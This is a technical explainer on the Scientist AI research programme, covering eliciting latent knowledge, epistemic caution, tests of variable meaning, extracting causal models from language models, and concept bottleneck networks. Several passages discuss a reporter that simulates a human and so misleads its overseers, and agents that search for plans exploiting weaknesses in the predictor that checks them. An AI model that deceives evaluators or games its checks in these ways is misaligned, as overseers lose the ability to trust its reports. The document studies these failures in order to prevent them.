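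Measurements can also mislead. The vault example was difficult because someone could tamper with the camera, which was a measuring instrument. If someone tampers with the flow gauge and contextualisation then enters "the flow was low" as a fact, the predictor receives a falsehood marked as certain. A builder could instead record only that the gauge displayed a low flow, and leave the real flow as another latent variable. The paper's definition of a factual observation, "a directly measured value", allows either approach. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualisation to make rare errors, and recommend data-quality checks and more frequent abstention where safety is at stake.

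Hard decisions like this remain because contextualisation still lacks a finished algorithm. The paper allows designers to give some scientific statements factual status, and one of its examples is "The Earth orbits the Sun". Nobody reads that off an instrument as one reads a river gauge, so someone has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Those decisions are human labels, and the vault example showed that mistakes in human labels favour the human simulator. The risk is probably small if such statements are few and well established, but it would grow if builders used the factual form more freely to get more training data.

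Bengio and colleagues assume that a predictor with enough contextualised data and computing power will have *semantic coverage*, meaning that it won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out. For example, "the gate was open" could mean fully open or slightly ajar, and a predictor with semantic coverage would leave some probability on both readings. They point to the language skills of existing models, but acknowledge that these skills don't guarantee that a variable refers to what its words describe.

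After the talk, someone asked Bengio which part of the research programme might prove hardest. He picked the risk that the meaning of the latent variables might drift into something else. He had arguments that it shouldn't, but he couldn't completely rule it out.

### Confident answers and withheld ones

Bengio offers a guarantee that he considers sufficient for safety but weaker than a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He counts an answer as "true" if the predictor assigns the statement a probability close to 1, "false" if the probability is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. He argues that with enough data and computing power, we can trust a "true" or "false". The answer might still be "unknown" for a question the predictor could have answered.

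The formal paper calls the corresponding property *epistemic caution*. It compares the trained predictor *Q* with *P_n*, the ideal reasoner who has seen the same data, using a margin ρ (rho). With ρ = 0.1, the predictor fails on a question in either of two cases:

- *Q* gives a probability above 0.95 while *P_n* gives one below 0.9.
- *Q* gives a probability below 0.05 while *P_n* gives one above 0.1.

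Training produces an epistemically cautious predictor if, for any margin, the share of such failures among the questions asked in use shrinks to zero as training continues. If the records support a probability of 0.8 that the gate was open, an answer of 0.97 is a failure but an answer of 0.5 is not. A predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would therefore count as cautious, even though its answers would be useless.

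The proof takes one step. With ρ = 0.1, a failure requires *Q* and *P_n* to differ by more than 0.05, and Bengio and colleagues assume that training shrinks the difference to zero on almost all questions. The guarantee depends almost entirely on that assumption, which still allows overconfident answers to rare questions at any finite stage of training. This is a concern in the vault, where the system searches through many plans for one that gets approval. The search could lead it to the very questions on which the predictor is overconfident. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from the paper's scope, and Bengio mentions in the talk that designers will have to stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the predictor that checks them.

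The guarantee has to work differently for future events, because reasoning can't show today whether the valley will flood next winter. Bengio suggests asking instead whether the probability of a flood, given the data, lies in a range such as 0.04 to 0.05. The data and the prior assumptions fix that probability, so the question has a definite answer that enough computation could find. That answer is enough for a safety check, which compares the probability of harm with a threshold.

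Epistemic caution doesn't protect against drift in meaning, because it compares two probabilities for the same variable without testing what the variable represents. If "the gate was open" has come to mean "the lamp was green", the predictor can be confident and correct about the lamp while misleading the council about the gate. Bengio and colleagues therefore require semantic coverage as a separate condition before they call a predictor accurate.

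The paper accepts that, under the weaker guarantee, a network's hidden layers might contain conclusions that never appear in its language output, and it doesn't count this as a failure of caution. Bengio responds by treating uncertainty about harm as a reason not to act. This works when doing nothing is safe. In the valley, though, an answer of "unknown" on a storm night could leave the gate shut, which is the dangerous position. The paper leaves cases where abstaining is itself risky for separate analysis.

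### Concepts with no human counterpart

In the examples so far, the predictor has had something inside it that corresponds to a gate or a diamond, but a predictor might instead use concepts that people don't have. Christiano and colleagues imagine one system that models the world as atoms, and another that predicts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing anyone's preferences. They worry most about messier cases, where a person looking inside the system would not recognise its concepts as concepts. In 2021 they could not say whether this mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of their problem.

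Some mismatches do little harm. A flood predictor might learn a useful but unnamed quantity that combines soil, season and upstream weather. If that quantity makes the predicted probability of "the valley floods" more accurate, the council gets a better forecast, even though the explanation is incomplete. Similarly, the vault's owners don't need to understand how a thief fooled the camera if the reporter's output correctly shows that the diamond is gone. Mismatches become dangerous when nothing in the predictor corresponds simply to the diamond being there.

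A preference for simplicity can favour the wrong reporter when the predictor's concepts differ greatly from ours. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. That model is large, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, with no obvious upper limit, so beyond some point the human simulator is the simpler of the two. The same objection applies to semantic anchoring, which also relies on the intended meaning having the shorter description.

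LawZero has a partial answer. A Scientist AI predictor learns from the start to assign probabilities to sentences, whereas the vault's predictor learns to predict video and engineers attach a reporter later. Training on sentences should strongly favor concepts that match them. But the predictor's hidden layers can still use other concepts, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Explainer may never reveal beliefs that can't be put into words. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because a dangerous hidden aim would show up in other ways. People can also learn some of a model's unfamiliar concepts, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's, though those came from a game with fixed rules and a clear measure of success.

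### Testing the meaning

Bengio and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a Scientist AI should test whether its variables mean what they are supposed to mean. They name several kinds of test without reporting results. Applied to the gate, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Statements to compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "The gate was open" and "The company stated that the gate was open" | A contrary gauge reading lowers the first probability but not the second |
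| Paraphrase or translation | "The gate was open" and "The gate was not shut", or a French version | Equal probabilities |
| Contradiction | "The gate was open" and "The gate was shut" | Probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Entailment | "The gate was open all night" and "The gate was open at midnight" | The second is at least as probable as the first |
| Unfamiliar subject | "The operator wanted a flood" and "A resident stated that the operator wanted a flood" | The predictor still separates the fact from the claim |

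These tests would catch many errors, including a variable that means one thing in English and another in French. Most of them would not detect a variable that is named for the gate but tracks the lamp. If every sentence about the gate is really about the lamp, the answers to paraphrased and contradictory sentences are still consistent. Christiano and colleagues ran into the same problem when they considered penalising inconsistent answers. A person might notice that a reporter mentions tampering in one scene but not in an almost identical scene where the tampering is harder to see. Their counterexample is a reporter that still misleads people but gives answers that look consistent across scenes.

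Minimal pairs are more promising, provided the testers know the truth and it differs from what people believed. For the dam, they could leave the gauge readings from some nights when the lamp was faulty out of training, then test the predictor on those nights. A variable that represents the gate should at least be less certain when other evidence suggests that the lamp was wrong, while one that represents the lamp would repeat the residents' mistake. Testers can build such cases only where they have a better source than the people whose statements went into the data, so the method fails where a system has learned more than its testers know.

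In the talk, Bengio also suggested testing whether the latent variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This would expose garbled or reversed meanings, but an ordinary model is trained on the same kind of human writing, so it could reproduce the residents' mistake about the lamp.

*Truth in Contrast* (2026) comes close to these tests, using an ordinary language model's likelihoods as evidence about facts. It pairs framings such as "The following statement is factually true" and "The following statement is factually false", with five pairs in English and five in Spanish. This combines a minimal pair with rewording and translation. But the paper contrasts true with false, while LawZero asks whether a model separates "X is true" from "someone wrote X". A model trained on human text could do well on the true–false contrast by predicting which statements people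 call true.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to overcome the human simulator problem by conditioning a language model on many levels of oversight quality during training, then trying to draw out the model's knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would want when the model is used. The human simulator and the direct translator would give the same answers if nothing could fool the evaluator. But training can include only evaluators who exist, so success depends on how the model extrapolates beyond them. It might extrapolate to the truth, or only to a more careful person who is still fooled by the lamp.

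## How causal links and probabilities are obtained from the predictor

Once a builder has a list of variables, the extracted model still needs arrows to show what directly causes what, and probabilities to go with them. The obvious way to get both is to query the predictor. A builder can also infer what a system must have learned from how it behaves in many situations.

### Asking about causes

The simplest causal question is which of two variables causes the other, such as whether a storm makes the operators open the gate or an open gate brings a storm. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues put such questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Existing algorithms work from tables of data, whereas a language model can answer from the names of the variables alone. The updated version of *Deep Causal Learning*, a 2022 survey, reports that the two models beat the existing algorithms on these pairwise questions.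 They also answered 92% of counterfactual questions correctly, 20 percentage points above the previous best.

Asking about every pair of variables takes many questions when the list is long, since 100 variables make 4,950 pairs. In 2024, Thomas Jiralerspong, Bengio and colleagues proposed a breadth-first search in which the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of variables. One first asks which variables have no causes on the list, then what each of those directly causes, and so on. In the valley, the storm has no cause on the list, the storm affects the gate and the flood, the gate affects the flood, and the flood affects neither. This takes four questions, one more than asking about every pair, but for 100 variables it takes only about 101.

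A "yes" to "Do storms cause floods?" doesn't show whether the arrow from storm to flood is direct. The answer would still be yes if storms caused floods only by changing what the operators did with the gate. To find out, the builder has to ask about the storm while holding the gate fixed. With the gate shut by order, the valley's flood risk is 0.8 in a storm and 0.02 otherwise, so the storm needs its own arrow to the flood. The gate also needs an arrow to the flood, but a builder who asked only about dry nights would miss it, because the gate makes no difference then.

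*CausalBN-Bench* (2024) points out that the wording of a prompt can also change the answers, since it affects whether a language model interprets the variables correctly, and that recovering a whole graph is harder than judging one pair. Separate answers about pairs can contradict each other by forming a loop: the storm causes the flood, the flood causes the gate to open, and the open gate causes the storm.

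### Asking for probabilities, and checking them

A true-or-false variable with *k* direct causes needs 2 to the power *k* probabilities, one for each combination of causes. The valley model therefore takes seven questions, with one about storms, two about the gate and four about floods. Listing the frequencies of the eight kinds of night would also take seven independent numbers, but the causal model needs fewer numbers than such a list when most variables have few causes. If the model also includes power cuts, a blocked road and the neighbours' messages, each caused only by the storm, it needs 13 numbers, while listing the frequency of every combination would take 63.

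The seven answers fix every other probability in the model, so a builder can ask the predictor for some of those directly and compare. Suppose it gives the right answers to the seven questions and then answers three more:

| Question | Implied by the first seven answers | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the valley flood tonight? | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| If the valley floods, is there a storm? | 0.78 | 0.95 |
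| Will the valley flood if the council orders the gate open? | 0.044 | 0.084 |

The answer of 0.95 conflicts with the earlier ones, but the conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong. The predictor may have overestimated how often floods involve storms. Or perhaps the dry-night flood risk should have been about 0.4% instead of 2%, which would make 0.95 correct. The last mismatch is easier to diagnose, because 0.084 is the flood rate on nights when someone sees the gate open. The predictor has treated a question about an intervention as one about an observation.

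These checks can't detect a predictor that is consistently wrong. For example, the answers from the network trained only on the two-column log could all fit a single arrow from gate to flood and still be wrong.

In *BIRD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat a language model's inconsistent probabilities as noisy measurements and fit a simple network to them. They observed that language models give poor numerical probabilities but make fairly good rough judgements when they have all the relevant facts. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o1 model estimated the probability that each of four places should get a charging station, and twice gave two different places the same probability.

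BIRD would handle the valley as follows:

1. A language model lists the factors that matter, such as the weather and the gate, with the possible values of each. It also judges whether each value makes a flood more or less likely.
2. The program picks random combinations in which every factor has a value (128 of them, in the paper). The language model rates each on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the program converts to numbers from 0% to 100%.
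3. The program adjusts one probability per factor value until a formula that combines them comes as close as possible to the ratings.
4. For a new question, the language model works out which factor values the question implies, and the program averages over the factors it leaves open.

The formula combines the probabilities *a* and *b* for two factor values into *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 combine to 0.90, because two separate signs of a flood are stronger evidence together than either one alone.

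The formula keeps the number of unknowns small, but it assumes that a factor changes the odds by the same multiple in all circumstances. In a storm, opening the valley's gate cuts the risk of a flood from 80% to 10%, a 36-fold drop in the odds. On a dry night, the risk is 2% whether the gate is open or closed. If the formula matches the other three cases exactly, it will put the dry-night risk with the gate open at 0.06%. That error would do little harm here. It would matter more in a valley where opening the gate prevents floods during storms but causes them during a thaw, because the formula can't represent an effect that changes direction.

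Feng and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent of one another once the context is known, so in their network, seeing the gate open gives no information about the weather. This suits a council deciding whether to open the gate, but it misleads a resident who sees it open. The rating scale also handles rare dangers poorly, because it assigns 0% to anything "very unlikely", whether the real risk is one in fifty or one in a million.

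BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgements on 30% more instances than the language models' direct estimates did. This is a useful gain, although the comparison doesn't test whether the probabilities match actual outcomes.

### Several graphs for one table

A builder usually can't skip the questions and get the arrows from records of what happened, because different causal models can fit the same records. Suppose the only variables are the storm and the gate. In one model, storms occur on 30% of nights, and the chance that the operators open the gate depends on whether there is a storm. In another, the gate is open on 34% of nights, and the probability of a storm depends on the gate, at 0.79 when it is open and 0.045 when it is shut. Both models give the same frequencies for all four combinations. They differ only in what they imply about interventions, since in the second model opening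 the gate would make a storm more likely.

With all three variables in the log, six graphs fit it perfectly. Each puts the variables in a different order and draws an arrow from every earlier variable to every later one. They give the council three different pieces of advice:

| Order | Number of graphs | Flood risk if the council shuts the gate | Flood risk if the council opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
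| Storm, then gate, then flood | 1 | 0.254 | 0.044 |
| Gate before both of the others | 2 | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| Flood before gate | 3 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

In the earlier example, adding a weather column to the log solved the council's problem only because everyone knows that dam gates don't cause storms and that the flood comes last. A language model can supply this background knowledge, so combining questions to the model with data works best.

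Some patterns reveal the direction of arrows. Suppose storms and melting snow occur independently but both cause floods. If the valley floods without a storm, melting snow becomes more likely. When two variables are unrelated in general but become related once a third is known, this indicates that the third is their common effect, so statistical software can draw an arrow from each to the third. The valley's three variables are all related to each other, so this pattern does not appear among them.

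If several graphs fit the data, it is better to keep them all, with a probability for each, than to pick one. In 2022 Tristan Deleu, Bengio and colleagues trained a GFlowNet, the method that Hu and colleagues later used to sample explanations, to draw whole causal graphs. The GFlowNet starts with no arrows and adds them one at a time, never closing a loop, and it can stop after any step. It is trained to draw each graph in proportion to the graph's probability given the data. Given the valley's log and no background knowledge, an ideal sampler of this kind would draw the six graphs about equally often.

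Averaged over the six graphs, the flood risk is 0.093 with the gate shut and 0.068 with it open. The council would therefore lean towards opening the gate, even though opening it lowers the risk in only one graph, because the choice changes the risk most in that graph. Reporting each graph's estimates as well as the averages would show how much they differ. It would also help the council decide what to try next, since shutting the gate on a few randomly chosen nights would soon rule out some of the graphs.

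### Learning from what a system does

Interventions can also reveal a causal model of a system that can't describe itself. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) study robots and similar agents that carry out instructions in a simulator. The user supplies a vocabulary of statements, such as "truck 1 is at location 2", and a program learns what each of the agent's actions requires and changes.

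The program chooses a starting situation and a short plan, then records how many steps the agent completes and the resulting situation. It learns what must be true before an action can succeed by varying the starting situation, and learns the effects of actions by choosing which ones the agent attempts. Verma and Srivastava give the example of a delivery robot that has only started from locations painted blue. A program that only observes the robot could infer that it needs blue paint, but one that can place the robot at a red location will find that it doesn't.

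Verma and Srivastava prove that their program recovers exactly the causal relationships in the agent's true model. The proof assumes that the environment is fully visible, its rules don't change and nothing happens by chance. The number of queries grows with the number of possible facts times the number of actions. Their simplest test, with 5 facts and 3 actions, took 17 queries, and one based on the card game FreeCell, with 100 facts and 10 actions, took 535. They also considered having the agent name the condition that made a plan fail. This cuts the number of queries to two per action, but it gives the agent much more work and relies on the agent's account of itself.

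Unlike a deterministic robot, a flood forecaster has to deal with chance. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result that allows for this. Suppose a program decides each night whether to evacuate the valley. Evacuating incurs a loss of 1 unit and leaving people in place during a flood incurs a loss of 100, so the best policy is to evacuate whenever the flood risk is above 1%. Suppose also that the program adapts perfectly, without retraining, whenever someone describes an intervention on the weather, the gate or the flood.

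An outsider can work out the program's flood probabilities without asking for them. The outsider tells it that, with probability *q*, someone will cause a storm and shut the gate, and that otherwise a temporary barrier will keep the valley dry. The outsider then raises *q* from zero until the program orders an evacuation. If this happens at *q* = 0.0125, the flood risk with a storm and a shut gate must be 0.01 / 0.0125 = 0.8. Repeating the procedure for other interventions gives more of the model:

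| What happens with probability *q* | *q* at which the program starts to evacuate | Implied flood risk |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, gate shut | 0.0125 | 0.8 |
| Storm, gate open | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Storm, gate left to the operators | 0.0588 | 0.17 |
| Gate shut, weather left alone | 0.0394 | 0.254 |

The risk of 0.17 lies between 0.8 and 0.1, where it would be if the operators opened the gate on 90% of storm nights. The 0.254 likewise implies that storms come on 30% of nights. We can therefore infer both probabilities from choices about evacuation, without asking about the weather or the operators.

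Richens and Everitt prove that this works for almost all decision problems of this kind. If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of such interventions, its choices determine both the arrows and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its costs. The valley is an exception because the gate makes no difference to the flood on dry nights. No evacuation decision depends on how often the operators open the gate then, so that number can't be recovered. If the gate had even a slight effect on dry nights, the number could be recovered from a perfect agent.

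When an agent's choices fall slightly short of the best ones, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. If the evacuation program's choices can cost up to 0.1 units more than necessary, it might start evacuating at any flood risk between 0.9% and 1.1%. An outsider's estimate of the 0.8 probability could then be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Weak causal links can also be missing from the recovered graph.

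The result also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the events that matter. The flood example meets this assumption because evacuating people doesn't stop a flood, but a decision to open the gate would not, since it could affect the flooding. Prediction tasks also meet it, so the theorem is relevant to a predictor such as LawZero's. But the theorem requires good performance under interventions on every relevant variable, and few real systems have faced anything like that range. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the model.

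In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions change their surroundings. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals in the same environment, and show how to use its choices to estimate the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given outcome.

Suppose a robot operates the dam. When the reservoir is full and the robot opens the gate, the level is back to normal the next morning with probability 0.7, a number that the outsider doesn't know. The outsider gives the robot a goal for the next 100 occasions when the reservoir is full. The robot must open the gate each time and choose whether to aim for the level returning to normal at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Aiming for more than *r* is the better bet when *r* is small, and aiming for at most *r* is better when *r* is large. A perfect agent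 switches at about *r* = 70, so the outsider can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

Let *P* be the true probability, *n* the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle, and *δ* (delta) its failure rate. A failure rate of 0.5 means that its chance of reaching a goal is at least half of the best achievable chance. The error in the estimate is then at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

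For the reservoir, the error bound is 0.065 with *n* = 100 and a perfect agent. With *δ* = 0.5 it rises to 0.092, but if that weaker agent can handle sequences of 10,000 steps, it falls to 0.009. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are harder to recover. With *n* = 100 and a perfect agent, an outcome with a probability of 0.01 has an error bound of 0.014, so we might not be able to tell from the agent's choices that the outcome can happen at all, which is a serious gap if the outcome is a disaster.

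Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee gives no useful limit on the error in the recovered probabilities. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered them with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and that its choices aren't random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for extending it beyond those conditions. If every goal concerns only the result of the next action, even an agent's perfect choices provably give no information about the probabilities. The theorem is therefore of little use for a predictor that answers one question at a time and pursues no further goal.

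The recovered model also lacks some causal arrows. It gives the probability of tomorrow's state given today's state and action, but when two things change together overnight, it doesn't show which caused the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Both theorems concern what an agent's choices imply about the world, so they support the claim that an extracted model can be accurate. They give much less support for the claim that it is faithful. A program could satisfy Richens and Everitt's conditions by memorising the right evacuation decisions, like the network that had memorised the flood risks. Richens and colleagues state that their result doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan. They also offer a variation that comes closer to an agent's beliefs, in which the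 same algorithm recovers the agent's own picture of the environment, even a mistaken one, if the agent acts sensibly according to that picture.

### How well current models recover a hidden mechanism

Two benchmarks from May 2026 test whether language models can work out a causal model they can't have read about. Both generate a new mechanism for each problem.

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses small systems of true-or-false variables connected by logical rules, such as "Y is true exactly when R is false". The model receives tables of results from several interventions and must write a rule for each variable that has causes. A program then runs the rules and checks whether they reproduce both the given tables and the results of interventions the model hasn't seen. Any set of rules that behaves correctly gets full credit, however the rules are phrased.

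The amount of help varies. In the easiest version, the model is told the order in which the variables influence each other. A harder version hides the order, and the hardest also hides which variables are roots, meaning that they have no causes within the system. These are the shares of problems in which a system reproduced everything, including the unseen interventions:

| System | Order given | Order hidden | Order and roots hidden |
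|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 29% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 16% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 12% | 3% |
| Symbolic search program | 60% | 54% | 56% |

The language models usually found most of the arrows. When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4's arrows scored 0.89, where 1 means it found every true arrow and added no false ones. But it got the complete set right in only 28% of its usable answers, and one wrong arrow can cause errors in every calculation that depends on it.

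The symbolic search program, which uses no language model, looks for rules that fit the tables exactly. Given the order, it found such rules in 98% of problems, but they predicted all the unseen interventions in only 60%. As with the valley's log, several mechanisms fit the data. When Batzoglou added enough interventions to rule out every alternative that a set of searches could find, any language model answer that fit the given tables also predicted the unseen interventions. The models still found the right rules less often when the order was hidden, so ambiguous data doesn't fully explain their difficulty.

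The language models did much better when they started from a valid set of rules. In another task, Batzoglou gave them one such set and asked for a different set that also fit the tables, along with an experiment to distinguish the two. On the problems with a hidden order, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 11% when fitting the tables from scratch. GPT-5.4 rose from 62% to 84%. This suggests using search software to draft a causal model and a language model to criticise it. Batzoglou allowed the language models one answer and no tools, so the scores understate what they could do if they could write a search program, and newer models have come out since.

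In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model choose experiments. The model receives measurements of imaginary crystals, whose properties influence one another through hidden equations. It can then adjust one property of a test crystal at a time and see what else changes, before predicting the resonance frequency of a different crystal that obeys the same equations. At each step it writes down its current graph and its equation for the frequency, so the benchmark can score the prediction and the graph separately.

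Prediction accuracy and graph score often diverged. With six variables and only past measurements, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time but scored just 0.47 for its graph. When it had fewer measurements but could run experiments, its accuracy fell to 80% and its graph score rose to 0.80. A good prediction only requires the equation for the frequency, so a model can get it right while reversing the arrows between the other properties. Such a model would mislead someone who wanted to know the effect of changing one of those properties.

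The opposite failure, identifying the properties that mattered but getting the numbers wrong, also occurred. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones in four-variable systems, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 24%, although it found the arrows about as well as before.

Giving GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of experiments, instead of letting it pick its own, raised its accuracy on four variables from 48% to 90% but lowered its graph score. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, a summary by one of the researchers, takes this as evidence that a model learns the structure by choosing the experiments itself. A simpler explanation may be that the supplied experiments made the frequency equation so easy to fit that the model didn't have to work out the other arrows.

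Many failures came from stopping too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the allowed experiments unused. The model's final theory matched its own data 90.8% of the time in successful runs, compared with 45.6% in failed runs. When GPT-5-mini was given an extra step to check its theory against the data before answering, its accuracy on four variables rose from 48% to 60%. Anyone extracting causal models could add such a check with very little extra effort.

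Larger systems remained difficult. With seven variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 64% of the time and made almost five errors per graph, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows. An extracted model of a real dam would have many more variables, some of them hidden.

### Are the models repeating what they have read?

In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". They argued that a model can output the claim that storms cause floods because its training text contains similar sentences, without being able to infer causes from evidence. The early successes with pairs of variables don't rule this out, because they involved subjects that people have written about.

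*ReplaySCM* and *CausaLab* are better evidence, since no text describes their mechanisms. A system that could only repeat causal sentences would not find most of the arrows between abstract variables or gain anything from running experiments, so both results count against the strongest version of the objection. A weaker version still holds, because the models did much worse than the search program when they had to rely on evidence alone. When one of them fluently answers a question about storms and gates, the answer's fluency may come mostly from memory.

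Memory is often good enough, because people have written down the results of many experiments. A model trained on their reports has more information about interventions than one trained only on records like the dam's log. Memory is less reliable where common opinion is wrong or absent, as in the reversed apple world of Liu and colleagues. A builder could test whether the predictor is relying on memory by describing an invented valley whose operators shut the gate before storms, and checking whether its answers follow the description or the way real dams are operated.

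Even if an arrow in the graph is correct, the predictor may not use it to produce its answers. In *CausaLab*, GPT-5.2 could predict well without getting the whole graph right, because the task didn't require it to calculate its predictions from the graph it had written down.

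## How the prediction is made to depend on the structure

A network can output named variables and an answer without using the variables to calculate the answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such a network to identify bird species and features such as wing colour and beak shape from photographs. Its error rate of 16.2% was the lowest in their comparison. But it predicted the species without using the features, so correcting the wing colour from black to brown left the predicted species unchanged.

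A builder who wants the answer to depend on the named variables has to change the wiring. Let *x* be the input, *z* the values of the named variables and *y* the answer. In a strict bottleneck, *x* makes no further difference to the answer once *z* is fixed:

P(y given x and z) = P(y given z)

In the valley, *x* might be the evening weather bulletin and the operators' diary, *z* the storm and gate values, and *y* the flood. With a strict bottleneck, two evenings with the same storm and gate values always get the same flood risk, even if their bulletins differ. Swapping the bulletins while holding *z* fixed tests this. If the flood risk changes, some information is bypassing the named variables.

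### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues compute the prediction as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the input *x* into concepts and *f* turns the concepts into an answer. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to have one unit per concept, then train each unit to match its concept. The idea goes back to at least 2009, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), but early versions needed people to label every example with its concepts. CLIP and similar networks have since removed that need.

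There are three ways to train the two functions:

- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the concept labels, *f* learns to predict the answer from the true labels, and the builder joins them afterwards.
- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, then *f* learns from *g*'s outputs, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ (lambda) times the error in the concepts.

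In joint training, a smaller λ lets the concepts move further from their labels to improve the answers.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was to tell apart 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The other was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Training | Bird species wrong | X-ray grading error |
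|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Concepts as a separate output | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same 10 concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it raised the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points compared with the ordinary network. The independent and sequential versions got 3.4% of the concepts wrong on average, or nearly four of the 112 concepts per photograph.

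A bottleneck makes the prediction depend on the concepts, but it doesn't ensure that the concepts cause the outcome being predicted. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. If a doctor edits the model's value for swelling, the predicted grade will change, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

### Adding causal links

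An ordinary concept bottleneck treats every concept as a direct cause of the answer. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a diagnosis of lung cancer based on "smoking" and "cough" could then suggest that treating the cough lowers the risk of cancer. Gabriele Dominici and colleagues had already linked concepts to each other in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, but De Felice and colleagues object that those links capture only associations. Their version starts from a causal graph. People can supply the graph, or they can draft it from data with statistical software and use a language model to resolve the uncertain arrows.

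For each input, the network works through the graph from causes to effects:

1. An encoder turns the input into one list of numbers per variable. The list stands for influences on that variable that the graph leaves out.
2. The network predicts the variables that have no causes in the graph, such as the storm, from their lists.
3. For every other variable, a small extra network turns the variable's list into weights. The program then computes the variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes.

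The flood would be *a* × storm + *b* × gate, with *a* and *b* calculated afresh for each evening. Training maximises the following sum over all the records and variables:

sum of log P(variable given its direct causes and its list)

The answer is simply one of these variables, so it has no separate term in the loss.

One benefit is that correcting a cause updates everything downstream. De Felice and colleagues also tested whether they could block an unfair influence. They invented a hiring rule in which attractiveness affected whether an applicant counted as "qualified", which in turn affected whether they should be hired. When the researchers set "qualified" by hand, attractiveness no longer had any effect on the hiring decision. In an ordinary concept bottleneck with a linear final step, the effect rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because attractiveness had its own direct connection to the decision.

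In another test, every odd digit in the training images was green, and the test images reversed the pattern. All the models, including the causal one, failed because the encoder had learned the shortcut. But the language model had removed the arrow from colour to oddness, so when the researchers corrected the digit, the causal model improved the most, to about 90%.

This is still not a strict bottleneck, because the network calculates the weights from the input. Suppose the storm value is 0.5 and the gate is shut, which counts as 0. A weight *a* of 1.6 gives a flood risk of 0.8, and a weight of 0.04 gives 0.02. Two bulletins can have the same storm and gate values but very different flood risks. De Felice and colleagues prove that their network can approximate any function, whatever the graph. They present this as an advantage, but it also means that the graph alone doesn't limit which answers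 the network can give to different inputs.

The accuracy results show what this freedom is worth. Two of the tests used artificial medical records, one for predicting shortness of breath and the other blood pressure. De Felice and colleagues also repeated both with some of the concepts removed:

| Network | Breath, all concepts | Breath, some removed | Blood pressure, all concepts | Blood pressure, some removed |
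|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 71.0% | 71.0% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, linear final step | 71.2% | 56.0% | 62.7% | 52.7% |
| Causal version | 71.4% | 70.8% | 62.5% | 60.5% |

The ordinary bottleneck lost almost no accuracy when the list of concepts was complete, but when the list was incomplete it lost 15 points on one task and 10 on the other. The causal version lost at most 2 points because its lists of numbers pass on the remaining information from the input, as De Felice and colleagues explain. This deliberate leakage keeps the prediction accurate, but the graph does not show what the missing concepts contributed.

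### Averaging over sampled statements

In the Scientist AI design, the named variables are the latent statements that the Explainer proposes. Bengio and colleagues describe the averaging in words, which amount to this formula:

Q(y given x) ≈ the average of Q(y given x and z) over many draws of z

Each draw of *z* is a set of statements with truth values sampled from the Predictor *Q*. If the council has ordered the gate open and the Explainer proposes the storm, ten draws will contain three storms on average, which gives the same flood risk as before, 0.044. With four storms, the estimate would be 0.052, so a precise estimate requires more than ten draws.

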